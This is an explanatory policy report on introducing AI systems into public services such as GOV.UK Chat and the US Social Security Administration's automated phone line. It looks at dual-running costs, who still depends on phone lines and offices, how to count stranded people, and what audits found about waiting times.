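# Phasing in AI in public services without stranding people who rely on older channels

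## What a phase-in schedule has to settle

A phase-in schedule is a government's plan for moving users of a public service from one way of dealing with the state to another. It sets out who moves first, by what date and with what help, and what happens to people who don't move. Governments have written such plans for television signals, telephone networks and welfare benefits. They now face the same task with artificial intelligence, because AI systems have begun to do work that officials used to do by phone, by letter or in person, such as answering tax questions, recording the details of a claim and preparing decisions for an official to check.

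Departments seem to face much the same problem. The new service works for most people who try it, but some people cannot manage without the phone line and offices, which cost a great deal to keep open. If a department closes these too early, some people lose money or help they are legally entitled to, but if it never closes them, it pays for two services indefinitely.

### The terms

An *AI-mediated service* is a public service in which an AI system answers, advises, collects information or prepares a decision where an official used to. An *older channel* is a staffed phone line, office, letter or paper form that the new service wholly or partly replaces. A *non-adopter* is someone who still uses an older channel, whether because they cannot use the new service, prefer the old one, or have a case that does not fit the new one. Non-adopters are not harmed while the older channel lasts. A *stranded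 person* is someone who needs and is entitled to a service but loses it, or gets it harmfully late, because an older channel shrank or closed before a usable replacement was in place. A department can reduce its number of non-adopters to zero while stranding many of them.

*Dual running* is the period in which the government runs and pays for both the old and new channels. A department usually moves people in groups during this period, and a *cohort* is a group that moves in the same step. The *closing date* is the announced date after which an older channel stops. The *default* is what happens to people who do nothing by then, whether the department moves them across automatically, keeps them where they are or stops their payments. In a *managed migration*, a department moves existing users by notice and deadline instead of waiting for them to switch. A *backstop* is a channel that stays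 open after the closing date for people the new service cannot serve. A *pause rule* is a condition, set in advance, under which the next step does not go ahead.

### Adding, shrinking and closing

A government can add an AI-mediated service without changing its existing channels. The UK did this with GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant that answers questions from the guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service, which runs the website and built the assistant, described it in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) as "an additional choice" for citizens. The consumer organisation Which? noted that the chatbot does not aim to replace support lines, although ministers hope it will free those lines for complex cases.

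When an AI tool is expected to reduce calls, adding it can lead to cuts in phone services. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the responsible department's call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that the department estimated the tool could deal with up to half of them. If half the calls go, the finance ministry will sooner or later ask why the staff who took them remain. The accountants' body ICAEW listed the effect on helplines among its concerns in *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries*.

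Closing a channel involves a public date and usually a consultation, but a department can shrink one without either by leaving vacancies unfilled, shortening opening hours or letting the queue grow. The channel still appears on every official list, but for someone who gives up after an hour on hold, the result is the same as closure. A schedule that governs only closing dates therefore leaves out a large part of the risk.

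### Why dual running creates pressure to close

Some of the costs of a phone line or an office stay put when users leave: the building, the telephone system, the software, the managers, and enough trained staff to cover opening hours. Call these F a year. Others rise and fall with each contact, mainly the minutes an official spends on it. Call these v. With n contacts a year, the average contact costs

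F/n + v

If the fixed cost F is £10 million a year and the variable cost v is £5 per contact, the average contact costs £10 at 2 million contacts a year. Once nine in ten contacts have moved to the new service, 200,000 remain and the average cost is £55, even though officials do the same work on each contact in the same time.

The £55 is a poor guide to what any one caller costs. An extra call still costs £5, and a call avoided still saves £5. The other £50 goes away only if the whole channel goes. To see what this does to a budget, suppose the new service has fixed costs of £4 million a year and costs 50p a contact, and that total demand stays at 2 million. (These figures, like F and v, are for illustration.)

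| Contacts still on the older channel | Older channel, total | Older channel, per contact | New service, total | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 (before launch) | £20.0m | £10.00 | none | £20.0m |
| 1,600,000 | £18.0m | £11.25 | £4.2m | £22.2m |
| 1,000,000 | £15.0m | £15.00 | £4.5m | £19.5m |
| 200,000 | £11.0m | £55.00 | £4.9m | £15.9m |
| 0 (closed) | none | none | £5.0m | £5.0m |

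The government pays more than before until about 890,000 contacts have moved, when the £4.50 saved on each one covers the new service's fixed cost. Moving the first 1.8 million contacts saves £4.1 million a year, and closing the old channel to the last 200,000 saves another £10.9 million. Almost three quarters of the saving therefore comes from the last tenth of contacts, where people who cannot use the new service will be most concentrated. A business case based on the full £15 million depends on closing the old channel.

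In practice, the cost per contact can be lower because F falls in steps as a department gives up floors or merges teams. Several services can also share one line. Five services with 200,000 remaining contacts each, on a single line with the same F, would pay £15 a contact. But v tends to rise, since simple questions move first and the remaining calls take longer.

The formula has no term for the effect on users. A caller who gives up lowers n by exactly as much as a caller who switches, so a department that tracks only its own costs will record a stranded person as a saving. Few governments have a figure for the burden on users to compare with the £55. The OECD's *Building human-centred and proactive government services in the digital age* (2026) reports that only 28% of OECD countries have standard ways of measuring that burden. The same chapter found service standards in 32 of 36 countries,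 but only 20 had standards for making a service work consistently across digital, phone and in-person channels.

### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Most large public deployments so far have added a channel that gives information. The US government launched America.gov on 29 September 2026, with Google as technology partner. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) describes the site as drawing on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees and deadlines. Forms, applications and renewals are to follow from 2027. Some agencies have gone further, notably the US Social Security Administration, which put automation on its main phone line.

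GOV.UK Chat, in development since 2023, is the best documented of the information services. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a first pilot on the web, and 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a second, four-week pilot in the government's mobile app. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors often counted an answer as inaccurate if it covered only part of the question. The system answered 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% holds across those answers, about 79 in every 100 in-scope questions got a fully accurate answer, 12 got none, and 9 got one that was incomplete or wrong.

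That is a good result for a tool offered alongside a phone line, but it would be a weak one for a tool that replaced it, which the pilots did not test. All the participants were already online, and the second pilot recruited them through Apple's system for trial apps. The reported 73% who found the tool useful came from a survey in the app study with 45 responses. Some users wanted an adviser who could see their own records, which the system could not offer, and the team described a handover to departmental staff as longer-term work.

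The assistant appeared in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. Between those dates, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions. That is roughly 300 questions a day, compared with the 50,000 or so daily calls that the department hopes the tool could take at the busiest call centres. Use during an unadvertised release is weak evidence of eventual demand, but the gap shows that the UK was still far from being able to shrink older channels because of the tool. Trendall reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that May. The official roadmap page, *GOV.UK app*, limits the initiative to England and Wales and schedules "agentic answers", in which the system works through several steps to reach a fuller reply, for March 2027.

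Outside the richest countries, people still deal with government mainly in person. The Inter-American Development Bank surveyed adults in 11 Latin American and Caribbean countries in 2023 and 2024, interviewing nearly all of them face to face. *¿(Des)conectados?* (Pombo, Roseth and colleagues, 2025) reports from this survey that 48% of adults had completed their latest government transaction in person, 14% had done so wholly online, 10% had mixed the two, and 28% had made no transaction in the past year. Among those who had made one, about two thirds went in person and a fifth did everything online. The regional figures are simple averages, so Uruguay counts as much as Brazil, and the wholly online share ranged from 5% in Honduras to 31% in Chile.

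In the survey reported in the Inter-American Development Bank's *When Government Goes Digital, Who Gets Left Behind?* (2026), an online transaction took 39.8 minutes on average and an in-person one about six hours. The in-person figure covers an average of two visits, each with about an hour and a half of travel and almost as long in the office. Online was faster for every type of transaction surveyed, from taxes (34 minutes against 3.9 hours) to social benefits (37 minutes against 7.7 hours). People chose their channel, so the comparison does not show what a given person would save by switching. Despite the gap, 70% of those who last went in person would do so again. The survey covered digital services in general, few of which used AI at the time, but it suggests that a faster service will not by itself stop people from using offices. The bank advises governments to maintain and improve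 the offices.

### How AI differs from a television signal or a phone network

In the television switchovers, anyone without a new set or a converter box lost the picture. An AI-mediated service may need no new device if it is designed to work over any telephone. GOV.UK Chat, however, needs a smartphone and the government's app. When a reader asked what it offered people without a smartphone, staff at the Government Digital Service replied that the website remains available and that they plan to explore a web version. Even where a service runs over an ordinary phone, some people may struggle to hear the voice, make themselves understood or trust the reply.

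A department can also use AI to answer the phone number that people already dial, so that a caller with a landline and no internet reaches the new service without changing how they make contact. For many people this is the easiest way to switch. But the older channel can then disappear without a closing date, because the number still works after officials stop answering it.

Unlike television signals, which stayed much the same after engineers had tested them, AI services change after launch, often for the better. In November 2024, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. By March 2026 it ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and the team had designed it so that they could switch to newer ones. Between the pilots it also gained the ability to ask a clarifying question when a query was ambiguous. A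 person whom the service fails this year may therefore manage with it next year, which is a reason to delay closing older channels. But a test passed by one version doesn't show that the next version would pass it.

A viewer who lost the signal saw a blank screen, but someone using an AI-mediated service may not know that anything has gone wrong. For *New GOV.UK chatbot*, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a UK body that works on tax for people who cannot afford advice, asked the chatbot whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. It said no. In fact the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. Someone who trusted the answer would find out from a tax bill. The official source makes this problem worse. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that users of the first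 GOV.UK Chat experiment sometimes dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Officials make mistakes on the phone too, and a fair comparison would need their error rate on the same questions. But planners cannot rely on complaints to show where an AI-mediated service fails.

Finally, the older channel usually doesn't have to close for technical reasons. Analogue television occupied frequencies that governments wanted for other uses, and the UK landline switch-off follows from the age of the network. But a staffed phone line can run beside an AI system for as long as someone pays for it, unless it depends on a computer system at the end of its life.

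### Which lessons carry over

Because of these differences, the earlier lessons about equipment and engineering apply less well here. Handing out converter boxes solved much of the television problem, but handing out devices will solve less of this one. A single readiness check before the switch was reasonable for a signal, but a service that changes every few months needs repeated checks. A fixed date is also harder to justify. A broadcaster could cite the frequencies, whereas a benefits agency that announces a closing date is making a choice about money and can postpone at a known price, which is £10.9 million a year in the worked example.

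The lessons from earlier changeovers that still apply to AI are those about people and budgets. The cost of running old and new channels side by side is calculated the same way for any technology. Some people do not open the letter, or open it and do nothing, and what happens to them then depends on the default. Others need a person beside them the first time. Universal Credit, which replaced six UK benefits and moved existing claimants by notice and deadline, is a better guide to these questions than the television switchover, because claimants who missed the deadline stood to lose income.

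## Who still depends on the older channels, and how to count them

A department that wants to close a phone line needs to know who still calls it and why. One caller might have no smartphone, while another owns three devices but has a claim that no web form can handle, so a free tablet wouldn't help.

### Reasons people stay

| Reason for using the older channel | What could help the person move | What probably would not |
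|---|---|---|
| No device or connection | A device with affordable data, or a service that works over an ordinary phone | A simpler website |
| Disability, language or literacy | Speech, translation, or someone who explains | A device alone |
| Failed identity check | Another way to prove identity, by post or face to face | Training in digital skills |
| Distrust or preference | A good first experience, with a person to fall back on | A device or training |
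| Case too complex for self-service | An official with authority to settle it | Anything that leaves the person alone with a form |
| Reliance on a relative or adviser | Legal authority for the helper to act, or funding for the adviser | A reminder to use the website |
| Has not heard of the new service | Being told about it | Anything more expensive |

The largest recent survey of these reasons, by the UK's technology department (DSIT, 2026), gathered answers from 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026. The department wrote to randomly chosen addresses and offered both paper and online questionnaires. It found that 95% of adults had used the internet in the previous three months, but only 78% of those aged 75 to 84 and 46% of those aged 85 or over. Among people aged 65 or over, 12% had no smartphone, laptop, tablet or desktop computer, compared with 1% of younger adults.

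DSIT also asked why people stayed offline, though the figures include some online respondents who wanted to use the internet more. The most common answer was a lack of skills or knowledge (39%), followed by preferring to do things in person or by phone (35%), being able to ask someone else (31%) and worry about scams or harmful content (30%). Fewer cited cost (13%), disability (10%), having nobody to help (8%) or poor coverage (5%). Respondents could give several answers, and these eight shares add up to 171%. The average respondent therefore gave at least 1.7 reasons, and many people will need more than one remedy.

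A device is enough for people who need nothing else to get online. The UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2026) progress report describes a pilot that gives away refurbished government laptops. One went to a mother in temporary accommodation, who used it to apply for jobs and reach essential services. But equipment does little to close the skills gap between disabled and non-disabled people. In DSIT's survey, 59% of disabled adults could complete most digital tasks without difficulty, compared with 82% of other adults. Language is another barrier. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that people who did not speak English depended on family or friends for government forms and doctors' appointments.

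Surveys measure trouble logging in, which only partly overlaps with failing identity checks. Among users of government digital services, DSIT found that 13% had been unable to remember a username or password in the past year. The Digital Poverty Alliance's *DPA report reveals barriers to digital government services* found that 58% of respondents had experienced login issues. Cognizant, which sells IT services, paid for the charity's survey of more than 2,000 people. Most of the difference probably comes from the wording, since "login issues" covers far more than a forgotten username or password. Neither figure shows how many people failed because they had no passport or other record to check against. These people may never get in, whereas a forgotten password can be reset.

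Some people who say they do not want to use the internet still need things done on it. ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have...* (2026) summarises a survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Of adults without home internet, 68% were not interested or felt no need, down from 81% a year earlier. In the same group, 82% said that nothing would get them online, yet 45% of those who said this had asked someone else to do an online task for them in the past year.

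A department can't see these helpers, because when a son fills in his mother's form on his own laptop, the system records an ordinary online user. If he moves away or falls out with her, she needs the phone line the same week, but the department hasn't counted her among the people who depend on it. ISPreview reports that 42% of adults without home internet had asked for this kind of help. Of those, 37% had needed it for online health services, which many people would rather keep private.

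Lack of awareness is the cheapest of these problems to fix. In the Latin American and Caribbean survey described earlier, the Inter-American Development Bank found that only 43% of adults knew their government had a single online portal. The share was 66% among people with tertiary education and 30% among those with primary schooling or less.

### One person, several channels

A retired woman might renew her driving licence online, phone the pension office after her husband dies, and leave her tax return to her son. She is an adopter of online services for the licence, a non-adopter for the pension, and dependent on a relative for tax. A survey that asks only whether she uses the internet would miss her reliance on the phone and her son.

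DSIT found that 51% of adults had used a government digital service for driving and transport in the past year, compared with 26% for passports and travel, 25% for money and tax, and 19% for housing and local services. Much of that variation reflects need, because few people apply for housing in a given year. The 25% figure therefore doesn't show how many people needed a tax authority's online service and did not manage to use it.

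A person's ability to use online services can also change within a month. DSIT found that 9% of smartphone users without unlimited data ran out of data at least once every three months, and that 8% of those who found it very difficult to manage financially ran out every month. Such a person may be able to upload a document on the 3rd but not on the 28th. Illness can change this ability permanently, as when someone who has banked online for years loses their sight. Some people who have moved online may go back to older channels. The Inter-American Development Bank found that 80% of those who had completed their last transaction online would do so again, so one in five might not.

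A department closes a phone line for a particular task, so it needs to count the people who rely on the phone for each task. A total of "digitally excluded" people doesn't provide that count.

### Who wants a person, and for what

How much people want human contact depends heavily on what they are trying to do. Horton (2026), in *People still want a human touch amid public sector's AI push*, reported a study by the Contact Centre Management Association and Route 101 in which 65% of UK adults wanted more human interaction in healthcare, 52% in dealings with central government and 39% with local councils. Email was the most popular channel for simple matters such as changing account details (48%), but 55% chose the phone for complex enquiries and 68% for urgent ones. Route 101 has a commercial interest, as it is one of the suppliers of the UK tax authority's new contact-centre platform.

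Carrasco, Littig and colleagues (2026), in *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity*, found a similar pattern across 44 countries. Their employer, the Boston Consulting Group, advises governments on this kind of change. They found that 66% of respondents were comfortable with governments offering information and services around the clock through chatbots, virtual assistants or AI agents. Only 52% were comfortable with AI making automated decisions on access to public services, and 41% were uncomfortable. In service delivery, 65% wanted a human involved, either throughout or for complex services, while 22% accepted AI for everything.

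The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reported that more than 73% of 2,122 US adults told Johns Hopkins University researchers they wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in settings including medicine, courts and benefits. Respondents give up nothing by supporting such a right, and someone who uses the chatbot for most things can still want it as a fallback.

The British public is wary of AI in public services, according to an Ipsos poll for the consultancy Deloitte and the think tank Re:State, covered in Computing's *Britons fear AI could erode 'human touch' in public services, poll suggests*. Briefly's *Brits fear AI will strip humanity from public services* reports that 37% saw AI as a risk to public services and 23% as an opportunity, and 51% thought it might reduce human contact. Among people aged 55 to 75, four in ten saw a risk and 14% an opportunity.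 The reported figures include no older group, though internet use falls most steeply after 75.

These percentages describe attitudes and don't forecast use. Some of the 52% who want more human contact with central government will happily use a good automated service to check a payment date, and some of the 66% who are comfortable with chatbots will want an official when a payment stops. The split between simple and complex tasks appears in both the UK and international studies, so it is a sounder basis for planning than any single headline number.

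### Why the usual counts mislead

Estimates of the problem's size in the UK range from 1.6 million to around 11 million people. Of the roughly 56 million people aged 16 or over, DSIT's 5% who had not recently used the internet is about 2.8 million, and Ofcom's 6% without home internet is about 3.4 million. *Digital Nation 2026* (2026), from the digital inclusion charity Good Things Foundation, puts the number offline at 2.2 million and the number who cannot reach services they need online at 1.6 million. The Digital Poverty Alliance found that nearly one in five people could not use digital government services without support, which would be around 11 million.

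That last figure matches the total in DSIT's survey, where 15% of adults struggled with harder digital tasks, 3% could do only basic ones and 2% struggled with most. But the charity found the greatest barriers among people aged 18 to 24, whereas DSIT found that around nine in ten adults under 45 could do most digital tasks without difficulty. Both can be right if young people are skilled online but find government forms unfamiliar. Selection may also explain some of the difference, because older people who find online forms hard may never start one and so report no problems with them.

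A survey's method determines who can appear in its results. Carrasco and colleagues surveyed self-described regular internet users online and presented the results as representative of the general population within five percentage points. That margin accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for the people the survey could not reach, who are the most likely to need a phone line.

Researchers have several ways to include offline people in surveys, each with a drawback. The UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public attitudes to data and AI* tracker adds telephone interviews to an online survey. Ipsos, which produced *What the UK thinks about AI*, gives digitally excluded members of its panel a tablet and a data connection, though a person who has used a tablet for a year may no longer resemble other people who are offline. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel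 about AI?* (2025) oversampled people with low digital skills and low incomes to have enough of them to analyse. Ofcom (2026) returned to interviewing all respondents face to face for its 2026 Technology Tracker, 4,033 people in total, because that method best represents the offline population.

Even DSIT's careful design has gaps. About 21% of the adults at the sampled addresses took part. People who cannot read the questionnaire are unlikely to fill it in, and people without an address never receive the letter. The paper version also left out some of the detailed questions on how people use AI, so those answers describe only online respondents.

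In household figures, a home with fast broadband counts as connected even if one of the two people in it has never used it. A reader of ISPreview described a mother in her eighties who has an internet connection for visiting relatives and for her phone line, but does not want to go online herself. Ofcom's Technology Tracker reports shares of people aged 16 and over rather than of households, and in 2026 Ofcom added a question about whether anyone else in the home can get online there.

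Account numbers measure sign-ups. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* found that 74% of 1,279 UK adults said they had the health service's app or an equivalent in May 2026, but this does not show how many had used it to book an appointment. People's reports of their own use can also be unreliable. In DSIT's survey, 19% of those who used government digital services said they had used the GOV.UK app to do so, or about 15% of all adults (roughly 8 million people). But the app had only 563,000 registered users that May, after the survey closed. Many respondents were probably thinking of the GOV.UK website on their phone, or of another government app.

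Call volumes alone don't show how many people need help or whether callers get it. London Loves Tech's *Two million households at risk of being cut off* describes a February 2026 report by the Digital Poverty Alliance, which found that organisations can mistake low or irregular use for low demand when people in fact lack access. The report drew on a survey of people already in digital poverty, according to Rural Services Network's *When Data Decides Access* (2026), so it shows that this mistake happens but not how often. Consultancy.uk's *Digitisation risks shutting citizens out of essential government services* (2026) reports that callers in the Cognizant-funded research described helplines sending them back to the website. Each such call may be logged as answered, and the same person may call again the next day.

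Equipment counts have the same weakness. The title of Digitunity's *32.9 Million People Can't Access Critical US Government Services* counts everyone without a computer as lacking access. Many of them can check a payment on a smartphone. Others will give up on a forty-field form on a small screen, a difficulty that participants in the Cognizant-funded research also raised. The number of people shut out therefore depends on the task.

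### A count a department can use

National surveys can show a department which reasons to expect for people still using older channels. To decide whether to close a line, the department needs its own list of the people who used each older channel for each task. It needs to make this list before the new service starts and before it cuts staff or opening hours. Such lists are often missing. During the UK landline switch-off, for example, nobody had a full register of people with telecare alarms, which call for help over the phone line.

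The department then follows the people on the list. Suppose 100,000 people phoned about a particular benefit last year. A year after launch, 60,000 have used the new service, 25,000 still phone and 15,000 appear in neither set of records. For the 60,000, the department checks whether the right payment arrived and how long it took compared with claims made by phone. It does not count an online form as a success if an official later rejected it.

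The 15,000 need direct contact. Some have died, moved abroad or no longer need the benefit, and others gave up. The department draws a random sample of 600 and reaches 400, of whom 40 still need the service and could not get it. If the people it failed to reach are like those it reached, the number stranded is

15,000 × 40/400 = 1,500

Chance variation in a sample of 400 puts the estimate between about 1,050 and 1,950. The larger uncertainty comes from the 200 people nobody reached. If none of them is stranded, the estimate falls to 1,000 (15,000 × 40/600), and if all of them are, it rises to 6,000 (15,000 × 240/600). Extra money spent on finding those 200 people would therefore improve the estimate much more than adding a thousand names to the sample.

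They will be hard to find. The Government of Canada's *Barriers to access government services*, which draws on the experience of people who face these barriers, reports that many people on low incomes lack a stable address, phone or internet, so service providers struggle to stay in touch with them. A text message with a link would miss them, and an unexpected call about benefits looks like a scam. Letters, home visits and help from local charities would reach more of them. If each of the 600 attempts cost £50, the total would be £30,000, far less than the £10.9 million a year that closing the line saved in the earlier example.

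The list still leaves out people who become entitled after it was drawn up. They have no record of phoning, so their absence looks like a lack of need. A department can partly correct for this by comparing the number of new claims with the number expected from population data, by age, area and disability.

Governments are some way from doing this routinely. The Government Digital Service's *Designing public services that work for everyone* (2025) listed among its aims "a consistent measure" of whether digital services reach and work for the people who need them, but that work was still under way. A reader commented that, according to an analysis of one local authority's enquiries, moving them online increased repeat contacts from people whose problems were still unsolved. The reader gave no figures, but a department could test the claim on its own records by counting how often the same person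 comes back about the same problem.

### Whether AI makes the group smaller

These categories were all drawn up for websites and forms, and AI could change some of them. A system that understands speech removes the need to type or to find the right page. One that translates lets people claim in their own language without taking a relative along. A system that asks one question at a time and explains it may help someone finish a form they would have abandoned. Lack of skills was the most common reason in DSIT's survey, and it is the one that a good conversation over an ordinary phone line could do most to remove. People who now hand their health or money problems to a relative could deal with them alone.

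AI would do little about the other reasons people use older channels. It does not give anyone a passport to prove their identity, and a person who wants to talk to an official will still want to. The 30% who worried about scams may be more suspicious of an artificial voice that asks for their date of birth. Speech can also be a barrier, for instance to a deaf person who manages well with a website.

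The measured evidence mostly concerns people who were already online. According to ISPreview, the share of UK adults who used AI tools rose from 31% to 54% in a year. DSIT found that 59% of adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in the previous three months, but only 8% of people aged 85 or over had. Since 46% of that age group used the internet, roughly one in six of its internet users had used generative AI, compared with more than six in ten of all internet users. AI use falls with age even more steeply than internet use. Good Things Foundation found that 72% of adults lacked confidence in using AI in daily life. These figures mainly reflect chatbots that people seek out on a screen, and an AI system that answers a phone number they already know might do better with the same people.

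Carrasco and colleagues found that 60% of people with at least intermediate AI skills would let an AI agent act for them, compared with 36% of those with less skill. They recommend that governments invest in AI skills because they think practice makes people more comfortable. The survey cannot establish that, because people who were already comfortable are also more likely to practise.

None of these surveys, and neither of the GOV.UK Chat pilots, measured whether AI helped anyone who could not use a website complete a claim. A department with a phone line could measure this by randomly offering some callers the AI system and others an official, then comparing how many in each group received the right outcome. Callers who got stuck with the AI system would have a quick way back to an official. Separate results for older callers, disabled callers and those who speak little English would show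 which groups of non-adopters the system had helped.

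## What happens when AI answers the phone and offices lose staff

Between August 2024 and January 2026 the US Social Security Administration put an AI system on its main phone line and lost about an eighth of its staff, without running the randomised comparison described above. The agency pays benefits to 75 million retired people, disabled people and surviving relatives. They deal with it through a national 800 number, a website and about 1,230 local field offices. It counts calls and visits in detail, so the case shows unusually clearly what happens when automation and staff cuts arrive together. (The agency's fiscal 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025.)

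### A new phone system with fewer people behind it

The Social Security Administration (SSA) replaced its phone platform in August 2024. The old platform started turning callers away with a busy message at about 12,000 calls, whereas some single queues on the new one can hold 40,000. The new platform includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions, and automated menus let callers check a claim or order a form without waiting for an official. These details come from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren.

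Early in 2025, a new law affecting the benefits of more than 3.2 million people brought a surge of calls to the Social Security Administration. In March, 29% of attempts to reach an official got a busy message. Staff were leaving at the same time. The agency's leaders aimed to cut 7,000 employees and offered early retirement and payments to leave, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. The number of staff available to answer the 800 number fell from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 in June 2025.

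In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the phones, and they did no office work on those days. The number of staff answering the phones rose by 24% between June and July, and the published average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. The auditors credited both the platform and the staff moves for the year's improvement. But automated systems had been taking millions of calls a month since long before July, so the extra staff probably explain more of that month's sudden drop.

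### How much the automation handled

The auditors reported that automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025. Both figures are uncertain because, until April 2025, the agency counted automated responses instead of calls. A caller who asked about a replacement card and then an office location was counted twice. The auditors accepted only the monthly counts from May 2025 onward.

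A table that the Social Security Administration sent to Senator Susan Collins in 2026 can be used to estimate the effect. It lists 24.7 million automated calls to the 800 number from October 2024 to April 2025. Subtracting those from the audit's full-year total of 34.7 million leaves 10 million for the five months after the correction, or 2 million a month. From October 2025 to April 2026, the table lists 13.2 million, or 1.9 million a month. A steady rate of about 2 million a month therefore looks more reliable than 2.9 million.

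The starting point is also uncertain. The same table gives 6.7 million automated calls for October 2023 to April 2024, or almost a million a month. That is three times the audit's figure for that year, which the auditors had not checked. In the agency's table, automated calls roughly doubled in two years. Officials on the 800 number took 6.6 million more calls over the same period, slightly more than the increase in automated calls, and total calls served rose by 56%.

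It is harder to tell whether the automated calls helped anyone. Of callers who answered a survey after speaking to an official, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. The agency did not survey callers who dealt only with the automated system. It collected their feedback through its website, which many people phone to avoid using. From May to September 2025, 3.8 million callers hung up while in the automated system without completing a task or giving it an answer, compared with about 10 million whom the system handled. Some of those who hung up may have found what they needed in a recorded message and others may have given up, but the logs do not separate the two groups.

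### What the auditors found about waiting

The auditors recalculated the published monthly figures from the phone data and found them accurate. They also concluded that service had improved, as their figures for three months of fiscal 2025 show.

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published average speed of answer | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average wait for callers who stayed on hold | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
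| Average wait for a callback | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |
| Staff available for the line | 4,672 | 4,518 | 4,899 |

The first three rows differ so much because of how the agency treats callbacks. When the estimated wait exceeds five minutes, the system offers to call back. A caller who accepts straight away enters the average with a wait of zero. Over the year 23.8 million callers received callbacks, and 9.3 million stayed on hold until an official answered. According to Nextgov/FCW, those who stayed on hold waited 59 minutes on average. Counting callbacks as zero gives

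(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / 33.1 = 17 minutes

which is close to the published average of about 16. Counting the actual average wait for a callback, 109 minutes, gives

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 109) / 33.1 = 95 minutes

A person waiting for a callback can cook or work, and most people would prefer that to an hour on hold. But they have to keep the phone free and within reach, and the system stops calling after three unanswered attempts. The agency also cancels any callback it has not made by the end of the day, so the caller has to start again. This is harder for people who share or borrow a phone.

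About 25 million of the roughly 94 million calls that year ended without service because callers hung up, missed a callback, had their callback dropped at the end of the day or got a busy message. The published average wait excludes the time these callers spent waiting, so someone who gives up after 38 minutes doesn't affect it. One person may have made several of these calls, so the number of people who got no help is unknown. The agency also had no median wait, which would have shown how long a typical caller waited.

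The audit covered only the 800 number, not calls made directly to field offices or what happened in the offices that lent staff to the phones. Managers told the auditors they had seen no major problems in those offices.

The agency took the audit as vindication and quoted its finding on accuracy in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). Critics questioned how complete the published audit was. *Trump is Illegally Undermining Oversight of His Social Security Sabotage*, by the advocacy group Social Security Works, responded to a Washington Post report that the watchdog had modified the audit after the agency reviewed it. Romig and O’Connor's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* (2026) reports that the data missing from the audit put the average total wait over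 the year at between 45 minutes and two hours. The 95 minutes calculated above is within that range.

The agency had also stopped publishing most of these figures. In March 2025 its website showed average hold times and callback waits. In July it removed everything except the average speed of answer, the calls handled by automation, the total served and the share of calls answered within set times. Commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that publishing long waits might discourage people from calling. His worry is reasonable, but anyone planning the next staff cut needs the withdrawn figures more than those still published.

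### Offices with fewer staff and almost as many visitors

While it moved staff to the phones, the agency planned for far fewer office visits. More than 31 million people had visited in fiscal 2025, and internal documents set a limit of 15 million for fiscal 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security wants about 15 million fewer visits in its field offices*. To reduce visits, the agency planned to let people do more online, such as checking a claim or viewing their Social Security number.

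The offices passed that ceiling before the end of April, by which time the agency's table shows 16.9 million visitors in seven months. They had served nearly 30 million by the end of the fiscal year, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History* (2026), a news summary of the agency's October release. Visits fell by less than 2 million instead of the planned drop of about 16 million.

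Between October–April of fiscal 2024 and the same months of fiscal 2026, online transactions rose by 104 million and office visits fell by 1.7 million, or about 60 extra transactions for each fewer visit. Much of the online growth probably came from people looking things up more often, which they would never have gone to an office to do. The agency also fell short of its leader's goal of 200 million online accounts. Robles (2026), in *SSA’s lead had set a goal of 200M online accounts this year*, reported 105 million by September.

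Inside the offices, the average wait fell from 29.7 minutes to 20.8 over the same two years, a 30% improvement that the agency often cites. Appointments explain most of the drop. They rose from 5% of visits to 33%, and people with an appointment waited about six minutes. If the overall average covers everyone, and each appointment was one visit, the wait for people without an appointment fell from about 31 minutes to 28. Appointments are a sensible way to spread visits across the day, but the office figure leaves out the days people wait for an appointment, much as the phone figure leaves out the wait for a callback. Romig and O'Connor report that most people who wanted to claim retirement or survivor benefits in August 2025 could not get an appointment within a month.

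Office staff also answered 20% fewer phone calls, down from 14.7 million between October and April of fiscal 2024 to 11.8 million in the same months of fiscal 2026. Automation on the office lines, which did not exist in 2024, handled another 5.7 million. Officials took 6.6 million more calls on the 800 number, but the offices' drop of 2.9 million offset a little under half of that gain. Some callers may have switched numbers, which would do them no harm. However, WBHM's *Efforts to shrink Social Security’s phone wait times are putting a strain* includes accounts from office workers of longer waits for other services.

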